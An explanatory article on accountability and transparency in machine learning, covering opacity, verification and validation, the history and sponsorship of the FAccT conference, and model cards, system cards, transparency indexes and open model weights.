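# Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning: How to Check, Explain and Certify What Learned Models Do

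## Why is it hard to know what a learned model does, and how does this differ from asking whether it is fair?

Accountability and transparency in machine learning is a field of research about computer models whose decision rules come from data. It covers how to find out what such a model does, how to check its maker's claims about it, and who has to answer for the results. The field took shape around a 2014 workshop that also dealt with fairness, and people still often treat the topics as one. These models help decide who gets a loan, which patients get extra care and whose tax return gets audited. More recently, they include language models that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer.

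A learned model is a program that gets its decision rule from a training algorithm, which fits the rule to data. It is hard to know what the model does mostly because nobody wrote the rule out, so it cannot be looked up.

### How training produces a rule

Some automated decisions involve no learned model. When a government agency turns its written eligibility policy into software, people set the rule and the computer applies it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes this from two uses of machine learning. In one, an algorithm imitates judgements people made in the past, such as the grades teachers gave to essays. In the other, it finds patterns that predict some outcome, and an institution bases its decisions on the prediction.

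Lending is a standard case of prediction. Suppose a lender has records of past borrowers: each one's income, how many payments they had missed before, and whether they repaid the loan. A simple model called logistic regression computes a number for each applicant,

z = b + w₁ × income + w₂ × missed payments,

and turns it into a probability of repayment, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The numbers b, w₁ and w₂ are the model's weights. They can all start at zero. The training algorithm goes through the past borrowers, compares each p with what happened (1 for a repaid loan, 0 for a default) and moves the weights a little to shrink the error. The change to w₂, for instance, is proportional to (outcome − p) × missed payments, summed over all the borrowers. After many rounds the weights settle and the lender freezes them. From then on it approves anyone whose p is above a cut-off, say 0.5.

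The training program does not fix how much a missed payment counts against an applicant. With income in thousands, one bank's records might give b = −1, w₁ = 0.04 and w₂ = −0.9. An applicant who earns 50,000 and has missed two payments then gets z = −0.8 and p = 0.31, and is refused the loan. At another bank, most borrowers who missed payments caught up later, and the same program, run on that bank's records, might give w₂ = −0.2. The same applicant now gets p = 0.65 and the loan. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) concluded that source code alone is of little use for legal oversight of such systems, because it contains the learning method but not the rule learned from the data.

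When a model has only three weights, the bank can publish them and anyone can redo the sum. But a credit model may combine hundreds of inputs through thousands of decision trees, and a large language model has billions of weights, hardly any of which means anything by itself.

### Where opacity comes from

A model is opaque when the people it affects, or those responsible for it, cannot tell how it reaches its outputs. Jenna Burrell's article *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), the starting point for much of the later literature, traces opacity to three sources. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a company protects a trade secret or a tax office hides its audit criteria so that cheats cannot work around them. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code or statistics even when given them. The third is the scale and complexity of learned rules. Burrell's example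 is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. It does not break a digit into bars and loops, as a person might, and its weights do not translate into steps a person would recognise as reasoning.

The distinction matters because each obstacle needs a different remedy. A court order can end secrecy, and an applicant without the technical skill can hire an expert. Neither remedy helps with scale, because an expert who can see every weight in a large model may still be unable to say what rule it follows. A refused borrower will usually face all three obstacles at once.

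Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that scale does not make a system unknowable. Somebody built the model for a purpose and judged it good enough to use, and outsiders can demand their reasons. Outsiders can also measure the model's inputs, outputs and outcomes. Aircraft systems are complex too, and their makers give strong guarantees. On this view, inscrutability is a choice that reflects who holds power over whom, and deploying a system that nobody can vouch for is malpractice. This is a good argument against a lender who blames the algorithm, but we can accept it and still not know what rule the model learned. Kroll grants that the mechanisms of learning techniques are generally hard to understand, and that audits can never guarantee to uncover them fully. An engineer may know why a bank chose its model and how well it predicted last year's defaults, and still not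 know what it will do with an applicant unlike any in the records.

People can understand what a rule does without understanding why it does it. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate inscrutability, where nobody can fully grasp the model, from non-intuitiveness, where nobody can see why its rules are what they are. Suppose a short public formula for scoring loan applicants takes off points for filling in the form in capital letters. Everybody can follow the formula, but nobody can explain what capital letters have to do with repaying a loan. In the later typology of *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), "shallow" opacity comes from power structures, "standard" opacity comes from the processing method, and "deep" opacity is uncertainty about what the data contain and what new methods or additional data might yet reveal in them.

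### What people ask for when they object to opacity

Transparency, in the definition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it (NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), now under revision). One way to supply it is disclosure, which means publishing code, weights, data or documents. An explanation is a different thing: a statement of why a model gave a particular output, or of how it works in general. Explanations can be wrong. If a letter blames a refusal on low income, and the model would have refused the same person at any income, the letter lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches how the model behaves. An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow its whole rule directly, like the formula with three weights. (Usage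 wobbles here. NIST keeps "interpretability" for what an output means in the light of the system's purpose.)

How an outsider can check a model depends on their access to it. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect the weights and internal computations. An audit examines a system or organisation against stated claims or standards and reports a conclusion. A certificate is a formal statement by an auditor or authority that the system or organisation meets a standard.

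Accountability is a relationship between people in which someone must answer for a system's conduct to others who can question, judge and impose consequences. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) treat transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient. For example, the lender could publish all of its model's weights even if nobody had the power to make it change any of them.

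### Doing what is claimed and doing what is right

All of these demands involve two questions, whether the model does what its maker claims and whether it does what it should. Engineers had names for the corresponding checks long before machine learning became common. Verification checks that a system meets its specification (a precise statement of what the system is required to do) or some other stated claim. Validation checks that the specification itself requires the right thing. A set of lecture slides from UC Irvine, which takes its definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, summarizes verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

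"Verification" and "validation" are used less consistently than the slogan suggests. Boehm's formal definition of validation, on the same slides, covers only compliance with software requirements at the end of development. Kroll at one point uses "validate" for checking faithfulness to a specification and "verify" for demonstrating it to others. *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation* (2025) notes that some authors find the slogan insufficient and divide each term further, into checks on the requirements and checks on the system. When either word appears in a standard or contract, it helps to check which sense the drafters intended.

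Failures of the first kind are familiar. Kroll and colleagues describe the Therac-25, a radiation machine that regulators approved based on its manufacturer's claims. A software bug let it deliver unsafe doses, leading to six accidents and three deaths.

A system can pass verification and still be useless. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *claimcheck*. Someone wants a program that sorts a list, and writes the specification "the output must be in increasing order". A program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list has no items to be out of order. A computer can therefore prove that the program meets the specification on every possible input. This proof is a correct mathematical guarantee, meaning a proved statement about behaviour, but the program is useless because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items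 as the input.

In their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a real example, software that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. An assessor recorded that one person had no foot problems because that person was an amputee. That system used rules written by people. With a learned model, the gap between what the system measures and what people want to know usually opens earlier, when the developers choose what the model should predict. The textbook's main example is an algorithm that a healthcare system used to pick patients for a programme of extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. The developers wanted to find patients with high needs, but had the algorithm predict healthcare costs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients because of racial disparities in who seeks and receives care, so the algorithm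 underestimated how much Black patients would benefit. It could predict costs accurately and still miss the people the programme was supposed to help.

This usual account assumes that the healthcare system wanted to improve health. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the system may simply have wanted to cut costs. In that case the target matched the goal well enough, and the objection is to the goal itself. Testing the model cannot settle which account is true, because that depends on what the institution was trying to do.

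### Why fairness is a separate matter

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts the system's builder, who asks whether it is working as intended, with the person affected by its decision, who asks "Am I being treated fairly?" Fairness research mostly compares how a model treats different groups, and one common measure is whether it approves the same share of each. The lender example shows that fairness and opacity are separate questions.

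Suppose the lender publishes its whole formula, and the formula takes points off anyone who lives in certain postcodes, where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group. Any applicant can check the arithmetic. The rule is unfair even though nothing about it is hidden and the lender applies it as announced.

Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with several thousand decision trees that nobody on its staff can follow. The new model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 300 of 500 from the other, 60% each, so it meets the measure. An auditor could confirm that from a list of decisions without learning why any particular applicant was refused. Equal approval rates also don't prove that the lender treats both groups well. The rates could still match if the model picked out reliable borrowers in the larger group but chose almost at random in the smaller one. Narayanan (2025),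 in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more broadly that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people".

The lender might also publish a fair rule but apply a different one. Outsiders test the published model and find nothing wrong with it, while the computer that handles applications runs last year's version, which uses postcodes. This lender lacks procedural regularity, Kroll and colleagues' term for deciding under an announced set of rules and applying them consistently in each case. They add that it is fruitless to verify an algorithm's properties, including fairness, if nobody can establish that the algorithm produced the decisions. So a finding of fairness depends on knowing whether the model does what its maker claims.

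Fairness is only part of the question of what a model should do. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a coach who consistently picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if the coach chose equal shares of every group, there would be no good reason for the choice. They hold that the question of legitimacy, whether anyone should use such a system for the purpose at all, comes before any comparison between groups.

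### From scoring models to language models and agents

Much of the early work dealt with classifiers, models that sort people into classes or score them. Classifiers are convenient to study. A credit model, for example, takes input in a fixed format and returns one number, and the lender eventually sees whether the borrowers it approved repay or default. A general-purpose language model is different. Its developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, then train it further to produce responses that people or automatic graders rate highly. An agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can search, run programs or send messages over many steps.

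Institutions now use these models for the same decisions as the scoring models. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) lists bail, benefit assessments and medical triage as settings where a generative model may inform the outcome. A lender can also have a language model read an applicant's file and recommend a decision. The rule for deciding then depends on the model's weights, the lender's instructions and the documents the model receives. An employee can change the rule in an afternoon by rewording a sentence in the instructions, without retraining the model.

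This makes it harder to establish that a model does what its maker claims. The input can be any text, and the claims are often vague, such as that the model is helpful or follows instructions. An agent's behavior also depends on what it encounters during a task. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) classes all systems that use neural networks as opaque in practice and in principle. It warns that the resulting unpredictability can weaken people's control over these systems and can make it negligent to use them where users can foresee dangerous outcomes. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, reports a general consensus that the tools for explaining generative models are still immature. Comparing groups also gets harder, because a model that drafts or advises may not produce decisions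 that can be counted.

The credit model had one target, which critics could debate once, but a language model gets a new request in ordinary English each time, and someone has to work out what would satisfy it. A model that writes software may also write the specification used to check it, so a mistake like the one with the empty list can happen without anyone having read the code or the specification. Amster and colleagues measured how well models catch such mistakes, using 3,234 pairs of an English requirement and a formal statement meant to express it. When a model compared the two directly, its recall, averaged over the matching and the mismatched pairs, was between 79.6% and 84.0%, depending on the formal language. In their own method, one model translates the formal statement back into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares the two English texts. This raised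 recall to between 87.9% and 93.1%. Part of the test used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, which passed all 182 of the mismatched pairs in that part.

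## How did a workshop on these problems become a research field?

The field grew out of a one-day workshop in Montreal on 12 December 2014. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas, who co-wrote the textbook on fairness, organised it at NIPS, a large machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. They called the workshop Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FATML. It led to a separate conference, which received 985 papers in 2026. Most of the research that conference published in its first years was about fairness, although three of the four questions on the workshop's agenda were about other topics.

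### The four questions of 2014

Hardt and Barocas were responding to a 90-day White House review of big data, which President Obama had ordered at the start of 2014. The reviewers warned that decisions based on data could discriminate even when nobody intended it. They also worried about an "opaque decision-making environment" and wanted more people with the technical skill to detect discrimination. In response, the NeurIPS workshop announcement listed four questions for machine learning researchers.

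Hardt and Barocas asked how to make a classifier accurate without discriminatory bias, and which formal definitions of fairness are meaningful. Their other three questions concerned what a model does and how anyone could tell. They asked how to design classifiers that can capture complicated patterns and are still easy to interpret, and whether a classifier stays accurate once the public knows which signals it uses. (If a lender announces that its model penalises capital letters on the application form, applicants will stop using capitals, and the model will lose the information that habit provided.) They also asked for practical ways to test whether existing classifiers comply with a policy.

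The talks covered an even wider range. mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a blog report by a member of the closing panel, describes an experiment on Google's advertising by Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta. They used browsers with no history as fake users and recorded which ads appeared. By the blogger's account, Google's privacy policy ruled out ads based on things like health problems, but the fake users sometimes got such ads anyway. Fake male users also saw far more ads about jobs paying over $200,000 than fake female users who had made the same searches. Those ads were actually for career coaching, so the advertisers may have targeted men. The blogger also wondered how far to trust such a result, since Google kept changing its system and the same test might have come out differently an hour later.

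Foster Provost presented an algorithm that explains a complicated model's prediction by ranking the inputs that contributed most. In one example, it showed which of a person's Facebook likes had led a model to predict that the person was gay. Sorelle Friedler spoke about fairness, including a method that ranks people only against others in their own group. Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed a system of encrypted records that would let an institution prove it had used the same algorithm for everyone, a property that Kroll and colleagues later called procedural regularity. None of the four questions covered this, because a test for compliance with a policy examines a classifier that the tester already has, and Felten and Kroll wanted to establish which classifier had made the decisions. The participants also argued over whether credit scoring models should be open source, and who would benefit.

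### Principles, and then a conference

The workshop met again in later years. The fifth, FAT/ML (2018), took place in Stockholm in July 2018. Other researchers started similar workshops on recommender systems, language processing and the transparency of data and algorithms.

The community also tried to write down what it wanted from developers. Diakopoulos and Friedler (2016), in *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable*, presented five principles to a general audience. The full text, *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, has 13 authors, among them Barocas and a researcher from Google. It expects the following of anyone who builds such a system:

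- Responsibility: offer people a visible way to seek redress, and give someone inside the organisation the job of fixing problems promptly.
- Explainability: be able to explain decisions, and the data behind them, in non-technical terms.
- Accuracy: identify and log sources of error and uncertainty, so that people can plan for the worst case.
- Auditability: let interested third parties probe the system, with documentation, an interface they can query and terms of use that permit it.
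- Fairness: make sure that decisions do not have discriminatory or unjust effects on different demographic groups.

Developers were to write a social impact statement showing how they met the principles. They would review it at the design stage, before launch and after launch, and publish it when the system went live. The suggested steps include checking a random sample of the data by hand and publishing the error rate, and planning how to retire the system once nobody is developing it.

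Only one of the five principles concerns fairness. Diakopoulos, Friedler and their co-authors kept some terms vague so that the principles would fit many kinds of system, but this left gaps. A developer could satisfy the explainability principle with a clear but unfaithful explanation. Auditors who query the interface cannot confirm that it runs the model that makes the decisions. Companies can also ignore the document without penalty, so it does not create accountability by itself.

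The first full conference, called FAT*, took place at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. The asterisk was a wildcard, as in a computer search, because the organisers wanted to go beyond machine learning. According to the press release from the conference, now called FAccT, they expected over 450 attendees, 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials. The funders included the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook Research.

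Fairness was the main topic from the start. Ten of the 17 paper titles in PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018) mention fairness, discrimination, bias or something similar. Two mention explanation or interpretability, and none mentions verification.

Benthall, in _Critical reflections on FAT* 2018_, complained that many researchers were turning ethics into mathematics and that few papers criticised large technology companies directly. Many instead examined software used by city governments. One exception was Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study, which found that commercial face analysis software performed worse on women and on people with darker skin, and especially on darker-skinned women. They proudly told the audience that some companies had since improved their products. Benthall reports that some attendees saw this as a victory, while others found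 it hard to celebrate better surveillance technology.

In 2019 the conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. That year's programme included the paper that introduced model cards, short documents that describe a model. The conference changed its name to FAccT in January 2020, around the time of that year's meeting in Barcelona. Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, describes new tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, along with sessions meant to bring in activists and others from outside academia. Accountability, explainability and auditing each had its own session.

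### What the conference publishes

The conference has grown quickly since then. It received 725 submissions in 2024. In 2025 it received 812 and accepted 218, according to the programme chairs' report for FAccT (2025). The chairs of FAccT (2026) received 985 submissions and accepted 325, or 33%, up from 26.8% the year before. They attribute the higher rate to the quality of the submissions and to a new procedure that let authors revise a promising paper and have it reviewed again. Of the 325 papers, 216 were accepted through this procedure.

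| Main focus of the paper | Accepted in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

Evaluation is by far the largest category. The categories sort papers by type of work, so a test of whether a hiring model treats men and women equally counts as an evaluation, as does a test of whether an explanation is faithful. The size of the category therefore doesn't mean the conference has moved away from fairness.

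In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) labelled all 224 FAccT papers and extended abstracts from 2018 to 2021 with one or more topics. Fairness came up in 69%, and transparency and accountability in 26% each, though accountability became more prominent each year. Most of the fairness papers compared outcomes between groups, and few looked at whether the procedure was fair. The accountability papers mostly proposed auditing tools or industry standards that companies could apply to themselves, and offered little on regulation or how to enforce it.

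The choice of data was narrow too. The three most common datasets were public collections of census incomes, criminal risk scores and German credit records. Only 23 of the 224 papers used original real-world data. Readers of much of this research therefore probably learned more about methods than about the models that banks and courts were using.

Laufer and colleagues also surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers, who gave the conference an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to other disciplines and 3.11 for how mixing disciplines affected peer review. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, and none of the 60 described their politics as conservative or libertarian. The averages may therefore not represent the community, but the topic counts do not depend on the survey.

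Others have asked whom the research covers. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) takes its title from psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. It recommends that the conference require authors to report which countries their participants come from, so that readers can judge how far a finding applies.

The 2026 chairs required authors to disclose how they had used generative AI. Some reviewers suspected that authors had let language models write text without disclosing it, which ACM's policy at the time prohibited, and some ended up policing the rule instead of assessing the research. The chairs want to keep the disclosure statements but recommend that their successors develop a systematic way to handle suspected violations.

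### Who pays for the research

Technology companies have funded the conference from the beginning, and their employees help run it. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argue that companies use it to certify their commitment to ethics, while the people their products harm get little chance to confront them. They compare the companies with the tobacco industry, which for decades funded research that did not threaten its business, such as work on heredity and cancer, and then cited the results as evidence that the link between smoking and lung disease was uncertain.

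Their main example from FAccT is an audit published in 2021. Pymetrics sold software that scored job applicants by how closely their test results resembled those of a client's successful employees. Christo Wilson and colleagues checked whether the software met the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 50% of the men who apply, it should select at least 40% of the women. The software passed, but Pymetrics had paid for the audit and defined its scope. Four of the paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including the chief executive. Wilson was also on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper.

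The published paper disclosed the funding and the limits on the audit. But reviewers may not have known about the funding, because they did not see the authors' names and the conference did not yet require funding disclosures during review. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

Young and colleagues do not show that the result was wrong, and they allow that a different arrangement might have produced the same one. Their stronger complaint is that the auditors accepted the company's definition of fairness. The audit verified the software against a specification chosen by the company that was paying, and nobody validated that specification.

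It is harder to say whether corporate money has biased the conference's research as a whole. In medicine, reviews of many studies have found that research funded by drug companies tends to favour the funder, even when the methods are sound. Young and colleagues have thinner evidence for FAccT, consisting of this one audit, the lists of sponsors and organisers, and Google's attempt to suppress a critical paper about language models that Gebru co-wrote. This evidence justifies concern about conflicts of interest but does not measure their effect on results.

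The conference had already suspended Google as a sponsor in March 2021, according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*. The suspension came after Google fired Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team together. In 2022 the steering committee voted to reject both Google and Meta as sponsors. It still accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google.

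In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, which the conference commissioned, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) acknowledged that such votes might exclude only companies that have recently been in the news. They found that 71% of the $365,000 in sponsorship for 2022 came from companies and the rest from foundations, and that 18 of the 72 steering committee members had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference. Seven of the 18 had ties to Microsoft, including Barocas, who declared the conflict in the review.

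Their case for continuing to take the money is partly practical. Registration fees paid for less than a quarter of the 2022 conference, and sponsorship helped to fund travel grants and keep fees down for students and campaigners. They also doubt that foundation grants would be free of problems, since many foundations are funded by fortunes made in the same industry, and a largely academic conference would compete with civil society groups for the grants. Shin, writing about the 2020 conference, had wanted more people from the criticised companies to attend, so that researchers could question them and work with them on solutions.

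Barocas and Hildebrandt made 22 recommendations, and the steering committee wrote several of them into the by-laws of FAccT (2023) that October. Steering committee members now have to disclose their employers, funding and financial interests. The executive committee cannot appoint someone from a for-profit company if it already has such a member. The conference is supposed to publish what each sponsor gives and receives. (On this last point FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* is less open, as it promises the final figures only on the conference's Slack, an online chat service.)

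The by-laws also set a target of no more than 20% of sponsorship from any one source. In 2022 the four biggest sponsors each gave 20.5%, so the target would have changed very little. Barocas and Hildebrandt had also proposed quotas for industry's total share, but the article on sponsorship contains none, so five companies could provide all the money and the conference would still meet its target.

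Young and colleagues also wanted many more activists and advocates at the conference, perhaps even a majority, and more open confrontation between people who disagree. The by-law changes of October 2023 did not address these demands. *'Taking Stock at FAccT'* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) describes a later attempt to give participants a say in how the conference runs. People proposed statements about its future and voted on them, first at an in-person session and then in an online poll, and the organisers turned the results into a report for the leadership.

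### Researchers who mostly publish elsewhere

Much of the work on establishing what a model does comes from other communities, which overlap with FAccT to different degrees.

Research on explanation overlaps a good deal with FAccT's work. Laufer and colleagues mapped the citations linking FAccT papers to the papers they cite and the papers that cite them, then used an algorithm to find clusters. Explainability formed a cluster about as large as the one on fairness in machine learning, but with weaker links to the rest of the map. Its most-cited paper, in which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues presented a method for explaining individual predictions, appeared at a data mining conference in 2016. FAccT researchers read and contribute to this work, but much of it started elsewhere.

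Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show how a program will behave, has the least overlap. It grew out of research on the correctness of software and hardware, and has its own conferences and an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks. FAccT's 2026 call for papers invites work on interpretability, audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) but does not mention formal verification. It also excludes papers without "deep engagement with the social components of computational systems", which would probably rule out a paper that only proves something about a neural network. A few people belong to both communities, including Aws Albarghouthi, who wrote a textbook on neural network verification and was on FAccT's steering committee in 2023.

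Language-model evaluation is closer to FAccT's present interests, given how many FAccT papers are evaluations, but general machine learning conferences also publish a lot of this research. NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. In *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), the track's chairs credit it with raising the profile of such work. A new test of programming skill would fit better at NeurIPS, while a study of how caseworkers in a benefits office rely on a model's advice would fit better at FAccT. An audit of the advice itself could go to either conference.

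## Does publishing code, weights or documents show what a model does?

Outsiders can learn a good deal from what developers publish about a model, but it rarely shows what the model does once people are using it. The early debate was about source code, because many legal scholars wanted institutions that automate decisions to be transparent, and disclosing the code seemed the obvious way to do it. Kroll and colleagues argued that disclosing code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that a decision process is fair. Developers have since begun to publish model weights and long documents about their models, but these address only some of the objections.

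### The argument against relying on source code

Even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do. Hidden back doors in security equipment made by Juniper went unnoticed for years despite expert review. Publishing the training code for a learned model shows even less, because the code doesn't contain the rule the model learns from data.

If a tax office also publishes its rule, someone it selects for an audit can still wonder whether the rule or an official picked them. Random choices make this harder to settle. If the office draws some names at random so that cheats can't predict who will be audited, a corrupt official could repeat the draw until a friend's name is no longer on the list. A computer can repeat a draw thousands of times in minutes, and the final list would look like any other result of the published program.

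The rule may also change after publication. Engineers keep adjusting search rankings and spam filters because people keep trying to get round them. Some models learn from every case they handle, so a published copy is out of date by the next decision.

Some rules, such as the signs of evasion a tax office looks for, only work if cheats don't know them. Kroll and colleagues add that a lender may have trade secrets to protect, and that the law may forbid it to publish financial records. They note that some signals are easier to manipulate than others. Loan applicants can stop typing in capital letters more easily than they can raise their income, so a lender that relies on income has less reason to hide its formula.

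Disclosure may also be unnecessary, because an institution can use cryptography to prove procedural regularity without revealing its rule, as Felten and Kroll proposed in 2014.

### The case for openness

Kroll and colleagues accept that disclosure often helps, and their comparison of testing methods supports this. An examiner who can read a program can run every test that an outsider could, and can also see which tests are worth running. For example, if the code treats all incomes above 100,000 alike, the examiner needs only one test to cover them, while an outsider could test a thousand such incomes and still not be sure that the next would be treated the same way.

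Openness also lets other people repeat the work. If a lender reports only that its model is 90% accurate, the public has to trust that figure. If the lender also publishes its training data and code, another team can retrain the model and check whether it gets the same result, though the lender would first have to protect its borrowers' privacy.

People also need to know a rule before they can contest it. Kroll and colleagues cite the law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who consider the transparency of scoring systems "essential". A cryptographic proof could show that a lender applied its secret formula to everyone, but applicants still would not know that the formula took points off for their postcode.

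Kroll and colleagues' objections to disclosure are therefore strongest when its purpose is to verify which rule an institution applied. Disclosure is much harder to replace in validation, when the public has to judge whether the rule is the right one. A regulator could inspect the formula in private, but applicants would then have to accept the regulator's judgement.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

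Few people can read code, so researchers also proposed standard documents in ordinary language. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions for dataset creators to answer about a dataset's purpose and contents, how the data was collected, cleaned and labelled, and the dataset's suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. A lender could use a datasheet to check whether a set of loan records includes self-employed borrowers.

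Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google introduced in 2019, describe a model's intended use, the conditions under which it was evaluated, its performance and its limitations, according to *MetaGAI* (2026). A lender might learn from a model card that the developers tested their model only on mortgages, and decide not to use it for credit cards.

System cards are longer reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their language models. They focus on possible harms, how the company tested for them and the safeguards against them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 has forty pages, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 has more than two hundred. The cards show which dangers the company tested for, and often compare the results with an earlier model's. Despite the name, most system cards focus on the model itself. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that they usually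 omit the rest of the system, including security controls such as logging and access limits.

A reader can use any of these documents to look for gaps in the developer's account, but needs access to the data, or to the model and the tests, to check whether the account is true.

Many model cards lack details about safety testing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. All but two had a model card, and about 75% had some safety information. That count is generous because the researchers searched for keywords, and many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without describing the tests or the failures they found. Popular models were no better documented,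 as the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face model cards in more detail. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but only about 60% covered uses the model was not meant for, and about 20% covered interpretability. These cards may be better than most. *MetaGAI* cites a much larger analysis from 2024 in which sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) likewise reports too much on performance and too little on risk and accountability.

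Even a complete card describes a model at one moment, and companies that run a model on their own computers can change it at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that let customers' software send requests to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one the company had tested.

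Published test results can't always be matched to the version of a model that customers use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which one it tested. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months. Anthropic came closest to making a match possible by stating that it had tested the final released version of Opus 4.7, but some figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest results from several internal versions.

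The companies' terms of use may also restrict outsiders who want to repeat the tests. Cohere's terms ban benchmarking. Five other companies restrict the use of their models to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think such clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking. Only one person scored the nine companies, although a co-author then checked the scores against the evidence.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

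The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their flagship foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other products can build on. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the index in 2023. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 cover its use and effects after release.

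*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time and discussed their disagreements. Each company could then correct or add to its disclosures. These changes raised scores by almost ten points on average.

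| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 58 | 41 |

The average had been 37 in 2023, so most of the improvement after that year was gone by the latest edition. xAI and Midjourney, both new to the index, tied for last place with 14.

Changes in the index account for some of the fall. The researchers made several indicators stricter, added 55 new ones and left only nine unchanged. They also scored a different set of companies. But some companies did disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither did so in 2025.

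Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell how much of a high score comes from questions the model had already seen.

The index measures how much companies disclose, not whether their disclosures are accurate. IBM reported that its model cost about $10 million to build. The indicator requires only that a company disclose this figure, and the researchers did not audit IBM's accounts. A company can even earn a point by explaining that it doesn't have some piece of information and naming the supplier that does. A company with a high score could still have an unsafe model or have published incorrect figures.

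### What open weights add

Unlike training code, a model's released weights give outsiders the learned rule itself, in numerical form. With this white-box access, they can run the model on their own computers and keep a copy that nobody else can alter, so two research groups can test exactly the same model years apart. However, a large model has too many weights for people to read the rule from them.

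A model's weights don't show what data it learned from. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for openness, examined sixteen notable open releases. It found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open software, requires before it calls a model open source. Developers could release more. For example, Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

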